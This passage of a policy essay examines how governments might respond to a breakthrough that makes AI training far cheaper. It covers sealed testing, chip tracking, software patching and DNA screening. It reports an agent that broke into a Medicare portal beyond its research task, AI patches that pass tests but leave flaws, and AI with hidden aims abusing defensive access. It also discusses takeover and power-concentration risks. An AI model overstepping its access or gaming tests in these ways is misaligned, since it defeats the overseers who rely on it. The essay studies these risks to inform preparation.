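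Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each keeps up in AI and makes its own society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that neither side would ever face a sudden and total disadvantage. That expectation is most likely to be wrong after a compute-cheap breakthrough. The promise would still make sense, because a government gives up little by renouncing attacks that would probably fail. Rivals may not believe the promise, but they would have less reason to strike first if they also understood that striking would not work.

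## Using a head start to build defences

If a government can neither keep the method secret nor safely attack the people who have it, it can assume the method will spread and use the remaining time to prepare. In the rediscovery model, that time averages about six months at server scale and three months on a desktop. Only defences that a state can build quickly, or has already begun, would be ready in time.

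### Who gains when training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that anyone who spends as much as before gets a better model. For example, training a program to label 93% of the pictures in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then, hobbyists could afford that accuracy, and a company with $1,000 to spend could train something better.

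Pilz and colleagues expect the owners of the most compute to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones such as finding security flaws or designing pathogens. They expect smaller companies to follow, and then individuals. To prepare in the interval, they suggest that governments require the leading developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results, and pay those developers to build defences they might not build otherwise.

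Using a head start to build defences works only if a large company has the method. If a few people experimenting with toy models find it first, as Byrnes expects, the government might have to give the method to a large laboratory to get any benefit, and more people could then leak it.

The extra performance from more compute must also be useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute would barely improve them. Near such a ceiling, smaller developers catch up in quality, though a developer with more compute can still run more copies of its model, or run them faster.

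### The same method on 100,000 chips and on 16

Suppose a laboratory with 100,000 H100s and a group with 16 both obtain a method that cuts training compute 1,000-fold. The table assumes six-month runs in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. The error figures use a formula from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*:

error = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute removes. The table shows only the error above 1.7. These numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's published scores, which were measured on different text.

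| | Group with 16 H100s | Laboratory with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Largest six-month run | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Compute the old method would need for an equal model | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Time to train the group's model | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| Copies of a one-terabyte model that fit in memory | 1 | 6,250 |
| Removable error before the saving | 0.25 | 0.07 |
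| Removable error after the saving | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The group could now train a model that used to need 2.5 times California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratory could train the same model in an afternoon, even if the work didn't split efficiently across its chips, and learn what the model can do months before the group finished. A government could use those months to fix the systems that the model turned out to be good at attacking.

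The method might also make models cheaper to run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a rough rule that doubling the effective compute for training halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. If that held for the whole saving in training compute, the group could run about 1,000 copies where it used to run one, and the laboratory could run 6.25 million. The laboratory would still have 6,250 times as many copies, but 1,000 copies hacking around the clock are a much bigger threat than one.

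Having more copies helps the laboratory most in a search. If a program contained 10,000 undiscovered flaws and every copy were equally likely to find each one, the group would find fewer than two before the laboratory did. But the group could still use any flaw that the laboratory had found and nobody had fixed.

Someone who needs a single answer, such as the recipe for a toxin, gains nothing from running 6,250 copies of a model instead of one, because every copy gives the same recipe.

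### How long a large owner stays ahead

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the advantage of a big budget shrinks because each further multiplication of compute removes less error. In the example, the laboratory's removable error is about a quarter of the group's before and after the saving, but the gap between them falls from 0.19 to 0.06. Gundlach and colleagues compare a fixed $1,000 budget with a company whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. The company's lead peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough for the best model, then declines. With an older estimate of how error falls with compute, the peak comes at about ten years.

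In their model, better chips and methods increase what a fixed budget can buy about 3.9-fold a year. A 1,000-fold saving would therefore give the small developer about five years of progress at once. They call the period of large leads a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They add that this period also lets small groups accumulate power.

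The evidence for convergence is mixed. On a public leaderboard, models that cost 50 cents to a dollar per million units of text have been catching up with the best ones. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by number of weights, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. Small differences in error can matter a great deal, as OpenAI's progress in mathematics after GPT-4 showed. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that their model may fail for reinforcement learning and for contests, where each side looks for situations the other has not met. Computer security is such a contest, so a large defender may keep its lead longer there than on exam questions.

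A small group may not need to catch up. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the compute needed for past kinds of attack, including a disinformation campaign as large as one around the Brexit vote, with 50,000 to 100,000 posts. Ten V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017 that cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign.

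The study measured whether the hardware could produce the material, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown models this small would succeed. The harms are mostly fraud and propaganda, which are much less severe than the catastrophes that would justify emergency powers. Still, ordinary research uses more compute than these attacks, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop the research.

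In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes largely agrees with an old scenario in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He thinks that, without some future technical breakthrough, such an AI would not care whether people lived or died. If he is right, patching software and screening DNA orders would hardly help, and the head start would mainly give the leader a chance to make the fatal mistake of building such an AI before anyone else did.

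A system that learned as people do might learn badly at first, which would give some warning, and it would need time to gain control of factories and power stations. These are reasons to hope for a head start, but not to count on one. Defences are worth building mainly for the case where dangerous abilities arrive over months, and most of them are also useful against today's AI.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

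Project Glasswing, which the private company Anthropic has run since April 2026, is in effect a rehearsal for using a head start to build defences. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. They had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, and publishes a running count of the flaws it finds.

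| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported and not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day over those five months. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

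The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. That number rose by just 15 between early September and early November, while the total of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the difference between 217 and 629.

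Both counts leave out a good deal of successful defence. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that they exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The open-source figures therefore describe the harder case, in which nobody pays the person who makes the repair. An organisation with its own security staff can move faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, working with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity.

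There are too few people to check and repair software flaws. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October and reviewed only about 6,000. It has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which leaves the checking to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

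AI can also write repairs, but often does so badly. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Both models have stronger successors, so success rates have probably risen. The six flaws were also unusually hard, so the results are weak evidence about routine ones.

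Even a correct fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. The open model GLM 5.3 exploited the delay between publication and installation in its attacks on Firefox.

A government with a six-month head start could do more to shorten these delays than to find flaws. It could pay maintainers and reviewers, starting with the few hundred programs that power stations, hospitals and banks depend on, and require those institutions to install fixes within days. It could also widen supervised access to the new model. Anthropic now has three levels of access for defenders, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Defenders who use a model through the developer's servers never hold its weights or learn how the developer trained it, so giving a hospital this access carries much less risk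 than giving it a copy of the model.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who learns from an AI how to build a dangerous virus still has to obtain its genetic material. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can check the customer and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. Until recently, this screening was voluntary in the United States.

On 5 November 2026 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from approved suppliers that do both checks. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, until October 2027. That is longer than the expected head start at server scale, and the policy followed years of voluntary screening.

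The rule also has gaps. It exempts sequences shorter than 50 units, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that an attacker could order many short pieces from different companies and join them. The rule covers new desktop DNA printers but not those already in laboratories. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress would have to extend the rule to privately funded buyers, and that the text for doing so already exists. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep American customers, which would be quicker than a treaty.

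*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030. Over 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would be stopped 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would never be stopped. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and public statements to leave buyers unsure which companies would let an order through.

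In an emergency, a government could order every supplier on its territory to immediately start screening all customers, and pause sales by any that could not. This would slow legitimate research for some weeks. The measure is useful however much hardware is involved, because it does not depend on how the attacker got the knowledge.

### Power, hospitals and vaccines

Some of the best preparations for a cyberattack are old-fashioned. In December 2015 hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and operators restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. Within weeks, a power company can practise manual operation and disconnect control systems that don't need remote access from outside networks. Replacing a large transformer often takes two to four years, so a country needs spares before an attack.

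Hospitals can keep offline copies of their records and rehearse working on paper. Ireland's health service took about four months to recover fully after criminals locked its computers in May 2021. Banks can almost immediately stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, which removes one use of cloned voices.

Disease is harder to defend against. The first Covid-19 vaccine won authorisation about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Masks and better ventilation work against germs nobody has identified yet, and a government can stockpile masks in months. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, regards DNA screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation.

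### Harms that favour attackers

Scher and colleagues reject adaptation as the main plan. They think better defences are worth having, but expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to make attack cheap and defence unaffordable. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could succeed until the repairs were finished. The backlog in Anthropic's ledger supports this last point.

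They also think superintelligence might produce unfamiliar weapons, such as advanced nanotechnology or new ways of manipulating people, and call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one such technology would be too dangerous to defend against. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, since nobody can list technologies that don't exist yet. But one threat that can't be defended against is enough for their argument, and pathogens may already be one. Pilz and colleagues agree, doubting that even a very capable protein-prediction model would easily find cures for toxins designed with a somewhat weaker one.

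Their disagreement with Scher and colleagues is mostly about timing. Before a discovery, the case for preventing it is strong, because no combination of defences covers every harm. Once thousands of people can train the model, a treaty no longer prevents much, and incomplete defences are better than none. Governments could still restrict physical ingredients. Making a pathogen takes DNA, equipment and practical skill, all of which are easier to monitor than a model file.

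### A public project or a licensed company

A state that wanted the new AI for its own defence could take over the project or license the company that has it. Both have a precedent in nuclear energy. In 1946 Congress made the US government the owner of all fissile material and the plants that produced it, and from 1954 it let private companies run reactors under licence. Owning a training method would give a state less control than owning uranium did, because it would not stop another team from finding the method.

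Governments can nationalise quickly when they have to. In February 2008 the British Parliament took three days to pass a law for taking over failing banks, and the government used it at once on Northern Rock. In the United States the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property, so the government would probably have to pay a company for taking its method.

Licensing the company would keep its experienced team at work, which matters when the head start is only months. The licence could specify where the weights are kept, which uses are allowed and which tests must come before each larger training run, and it could let inspectors stop the work. But officials would depend on the company for information, and the company would profit from going faster. A public project would remove the profit motive but leave the government overseeing itself. Congress split up the Atomic Energy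 Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Either way, the project would be under pressure to hurry, which could produce an AI that nobody controls. Scher and colleagues note that developers cannot set a model's goals directly, because nobody can fully interpret its weights. Some companies hope that AI systems will help solve this problem, but Scher and colleagues object that early systems may be too weak to help and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use for this.

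Defensive work makes an AI with hidden aims more dangerous. Pilz and colleagues point out that a cyber-defence system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. An AI with hidden aims could do the most damage with that access and freedom. The OpenAI agent that broke into Medicare's statistics portal had been asked only to research medical spending. Caution also takes time, since a leader that spends half of a six-month head start on testing has three months left to use the results.

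The 2026 record suggests that a government could reduce this pressure by doing much of the urgent work with models it already understands and keeping the new one in a sealed laboratory until evaluators have tested it. Existing models already find flaws faster than people can repair them, so a stronger model that only found more flaws would add little. This argument is weaker if a rival is about to use the same method without waiting.

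Whoever runs the project would also gain power over everyone else. A government with millions of capable AI workers could read every citizen's messages or replace the officials who might refuse an unlawful order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers, and argues that societies must agree on how to share power before superintelligence arrives. It recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

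Sharing the method makes it harder to keep secret, because each additional holder could leak it. The model's owner could reduce this risk by giving courts, opposition parties and allied governments monitored access to the model without sharing its weights or the method. An ally could then use the model to help repair its own power grid, but it would depend on the owner not to cut off access.

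## What order to act in and what must be ready beforehand

A government with a few months' head start has to begin with measures that work within that time and avoid measures that undermine each other. Many slower measures help only if work on them began years before the discovery.

### Lead times

The table shows how long each measure takes and the chance that at least one other team will have found the method by then. The percentages come from the rediscovery model, whose rates are guesses, and don't account for leaks or theft.

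| Measure | Time to take effect | Data-centre scale | Server scale | Desktop scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order to a company, or order to cloud providers | 3 days | Under 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Test of the claimed saving | 2 weeks | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Moving large clusters to declared sites | 120 days | 12% | 48% | 73% |
| DNA-screening rules, phased in at the 2026 American pace | 340 days | 31% | 84% | 98% |
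| Registering clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents | 2 years | 55% | 98% | Over 99% |
| New control features in most working chips | 5.5 years at best | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| A treaty that takes as long to agree as START I | 9 years | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A second team still has to train a model after finding the method. At data-centre scale, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes six months on 6,400 H100s. The lifetime-of-learning run takes one week on 500 rented H100s, and Byrnes's desktop-scale run takes four days on eight H100s. Training time therefore adds a useful delay only at data-centre scale.

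Secrecy orders and travel limits lose most of their value once the method is public, so a government should impose them immediately. DNA screening and software repairs keep their value after that, but they take longer, so the government should start them in the same week.

Preparation can shorten many of these times. An agency that already had a register of clusters could write to every owner in a day. Without preparation, even motivated organisations are slow. Anthropic and OpenAI know more than almost anyone about the cryptographic weaknesses they found, and are replacing their own encryption years earlier than planned. But according to Anthropic's published statement, they still expect to finish only in the first half of 2027, though critical systems will be ready earlier.

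### Measures that defeat each other

A sudden public cut in the compute cap would reveal that a discovery had been made and lead more teams to search for it. Officials could hide a threefold cut among scheduled yearly cuts, but not a 1,000-fold one. If the discovery is still secret, a government should therefore register clusters under an ordinary rule before it lowers the cap.

Secrecy also makes it harder to cooperate with other states. Inspectors cannot look for a training method that nobody has described to them, and a rival has little reason to accept inspections for a danger it cannot verify. Byrnes describes a similar problem for safety work in *Foom & Doom 1*. There is no time left to prepare once word gets out about how the new AI works, but while it stays secret there can be no public assessment of the risk and no widespread research on making the AI safe.

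Seizing chips warns other owners. A group with 16 H100s in a back room would hear about the first raids on the news and could move its servers that night. Raids therefore make sense mainly where the police already know the addresses.

Testing a claim can spread the method to more people. Suppose a dozen evaluators learn it, and each has a 1% chance per year of passing it on. If the method needs a data centre, the expected time until someone else has it falls from 30 months to 23, ignoring leaks from the discoverer's own staff. If it runs on a desktop, the expected time falls by about three days. Officials should therefore insist on a sealed test, which hides the method from the evaluators, when the method needs a data centre. When it runs on a desktop, getting a quick answer matters more than limiting how many people know the method.

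Telling a rival government about the breakthrough might calm it or lead it to start its own project. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which players had to take a position on a similar question. In the scenario, American intelligence reported that China would spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, within 12 months. An American company then said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried most about human safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

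The exercise could not show which group was right, because the Chinese government did not take part. Telling a rival is riskiest while the method is secret and the rival has enough chips to use it. But saying nothing is also risky, since a rival that learns of the project from its spies will assume the worst. A reasonable time to tell the rival is after the discoverer has tightened security and before it trains a full-size model, because a rival would fear a secret full-size training run most.

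### An illustration at data-centre scale

This case and the desktop case that follows are invented. An American company finds a method that cuts the compute needed for a training run from 10²⁹ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Forty employees know about the method, and the company wants to keep it secret.

**First week.** The company calls a named official at CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. The company agrees to stop adding people to the forty, and nobody makes an announcement. The Commerce Department drafts an export letter in case the company changes its mind. Evaluators bring a sealed machine and start small test runs. Cloud companies receive an order to report any customer who uses more than a million chip-hours. The full run takes about 28 million, but officials choose a round number well below that so the order does not reveal how much the new method needs.

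**First three months.** The tests confirm the saving in the third week. The chance that another team has the method is about 10% by the end of this period. Inspectors visit the large clusters on American soil, starting with those outside the big cloud companies. The company keeps its runs small while security staff move the code and any weights onto isolated machines. The president then asks China to join the United States in declaring their large clusters, and offers to open the American ones first. The risk is that China's leaders guess why and order a search for the method.

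In the first year, the chance that another team has the method reaches 33%. Congress lowers the compute cap, which reveals the secret, but by then inspectors know where the large clusters are. The cap still works once the method is public, because anyone copying the method needs thousands of chips. The worst setback would be theft of the finished weights, since a few servers could run them.

### An illustration at desktop scale

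A graduate student posts a paper with working code that trains a dangerous model on one top gaming graphics card in ten weeks. By evening, thousands of people have downloaded the files.

**First week.** Evaluators rent eight H100s and have their own trained model after four days. Websites remove the code when officials ask, which stops some casual users but nobody who already has it. Since the breakthrough is no longer secret, the government can share its test results with every other government, including rivals. Power companies practise manual operation, banks stop accepting voices as proof of identity, and DNA suppliers must check every customer or suspend sales. The police do not seize gaming cards, because they would miss nearly all of them and lose public goodwill.

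**First three months.** The first models trained on home computers finish in the tenth week, and by then people who rented chips have had theirs for two months. The government pays a company with 100,000 H100s to train a much stronger model in isolation, find the flaws that the smaller models could exploit, and send fixes to hospitals and utilities first.

**First year.** Hundreds of thousands of people may have trained the model, and nobody can count them. Officials concentrate on the physical things an attacker still needs, such as DNA and laboratory equipment, and on investigating crimes. If the method produces superintelligence as quickly as Byrnes expects, these measures will probably fail.

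If the student had told the government before posting, the first week would have looked more like the data-centre case. But the chance of another team finding the method within three months would have been 63%, so officials should have spent that time on defences instead of a register of clusters.

### What Barnett would build now

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, in four groups:

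- governments lose track of chips, or somebody defeats the monitoring on them
- training thresholds stop working, because of better methods, training spread across many sites, or failed limits on research
- somebody develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model
- restraint becomes politically impossible, for example because society depends on AI or states refuse inspections

He rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms, which he groups with running models for longer to make them more capable. The other three are the development of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can survive without people. He rates six more as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to untracked owners, and the other four as reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections.

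Barnett also maps how one loss leads to another. A new paradigm can directly cause the development of a dangerous model, and can make states more resistant to inspections. After a compute-cheap breakthrough, for example, a government that might admit inspectors to ten large data centres would be less willing to admit them to every university.

The ranking is his own judgement, but the part about methods is hard to dispute because governments cannot make people forget an idea. He recommends five preparations, which he expects to have relatively small costs today. Some of them would be much more useful than others after a compute-cheap breakthrough.

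| Preparation | Value after a compute-cheap breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Track existing chips, and steer small buyers towards renting | High at data-centre scale, and useful at server scale if it starts years earlier. None for gaming cards. |
| Keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places | Slows new large clusters. Little use against someone who already has 19 H100s. |
| Develop monitoring for chips | Useful at large sites. Of little use at small ones that nobody has found. |
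| Track AI capabilities, with reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers | Useful at every scale, if developers must also report large savings in compute. |
| Build diplomatic contacts, especially between the United States and China | Useful at every scale, though exchanging lists of data centres matters less as the hardware shrinks. |

The advice to steer small buyers towards renting compute deserves more attention, because a cloud company can cut off a rented cluster in minutes. The drawbacks are a loss of privacy and more power for the cloud companies.

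None of the five preparations would prevent a new paradigm or slow algorithmic progress. Barnett says restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, but he leaves the scope of those limits to other work. His plan would therefore preserve the ability to stop large projects but do much less about a discovery that could make them unnecessary.

### What emergency exercises have found

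Governments and research groups have rehearsed AI emergencies many times since 2025. Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by late 2025, each lasting about two hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. None of the scenarios in the published summaries is about a method that needs little compute, but several come close.

The exercises closest to this situation took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played the role of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model the government had backed, for cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, and the government lost the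 influence it had through FlowGPT's developer.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They relied on the developer's own account of the risks and found international negotiations too slow. They also concluded that specific instructions to the most exposed organisations were more useful than broad warnings or silence. The real warnings about encryption in December 2026 support that conclusion, since Caputo and colleagues report that a week of conflicting messages unsettled markets.

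The players in the Two Moonshots exercise also struggled to judge technical claims quickly. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage wanted faster action than normal government procedures allow. A compute-cheap discovery would put officials under the same pressure, and they would have less hardware to examine.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran an exercise about a different emergency ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus had escaped and started a pandemic, while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups. They gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning, which would help regardless of how much compute the model had needed.

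These exercises show how officials reason, not how a crisis would turn out, because the organisers choose what happens next. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried to measure readiness more directly in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). They rated 13 of 65 things a government might need to do in a crisis, across scenarios of escaped AI, seizures of power, biological attack and cyberattack. They judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13, while some scenarios of escaped AI needed 12 of them at once. The research team did the ratings, with at most two raters for each, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The general finding that governments could improvise few of these tasks is believable, because most need people, contacts and legal powers that take time to arrange.

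Mengesha and colleagues point out that laws requiring companies to report incidents rely on the government being able to act on the reports. They recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking which companies and allied regulators it could call on, both of which are inexpensive. For a compute-cheap discovery, the lead agency would also need evaluators who can train models, a sealed test machine, and draft orders that lawyers have already checked.

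Existing government plans are thin. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, says that no American federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on AI security incidents held by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. They covered how companies and agencies work together after an incident, which is useful practice, but a government would want to start earlier.

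Britain's National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency. Jarvis (2026), a minister, says in the written answer to Parliament *Artificial Intelligence* that a separate register in the science department includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises a proposal by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for emergency powers to direct AI companies, demand information from them and restrict access to models. These powers would apply to a company that had the method, but not to a student who had posted it.

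The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments five futures for testing their policies. In "Take-Off", AI advances fastest and a few companies control it. In "Open Frontier", access is wide but progress slows. A compute-cheap breakthrough would bring both rapid progress and wide access, a combination missing from all five scenarios. The office says the real future may mix its scenarios, so a department could test this combination without waiting for a new edition.

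Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI company executives also expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack, and that their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. A company would be better prepared for a compute-cheap discovery if it had also rehearsed calling the government.

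### Byrnes's preparation

Byrnes thinks technical preparation matters most. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that before the new kind of AI looks relevant at all, researchers must work out how to align it, which means making it pursue the aims its developers intend, and how to test it safely in isolation. He expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps in a single training run of a couple of weeks.

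One group could slow this down if it had a long lead and excellent secrecy, and spent the lead on careful testing. Byrnes thinks that would gain months at best. The test results might also be misleading, because an AI that keeps learning could fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. He does not expect the new AI to help with alignment in time, because he thinks that once it could help, turning it into superintelligence would be much easier than making it safe.

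People can follow his advice now, without a treaty or a register of chips. If the new AI resembles the brain, as he expects, researchers can already study brains to learn what they will face. But nobody has the algorithm yet, so work on aligning it may address the wrong system. A solution also protects people only if all of the tens of thousands of possible developers he expects use it.

Alignment research would therefore have to produce something that is easy to use and does not weaken the AI, or else give the first careful developer a safe system strong enough to protect everyone from later systems. The second option would give one developer enormous power, a danger Byrnes acknowledges and sees no way to avoid. Governments can fund this research while preparing their own response, and it would cost far less than buying back chips. A sealed laboratory that evaluators have already tried out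 would serve both the research and the response.
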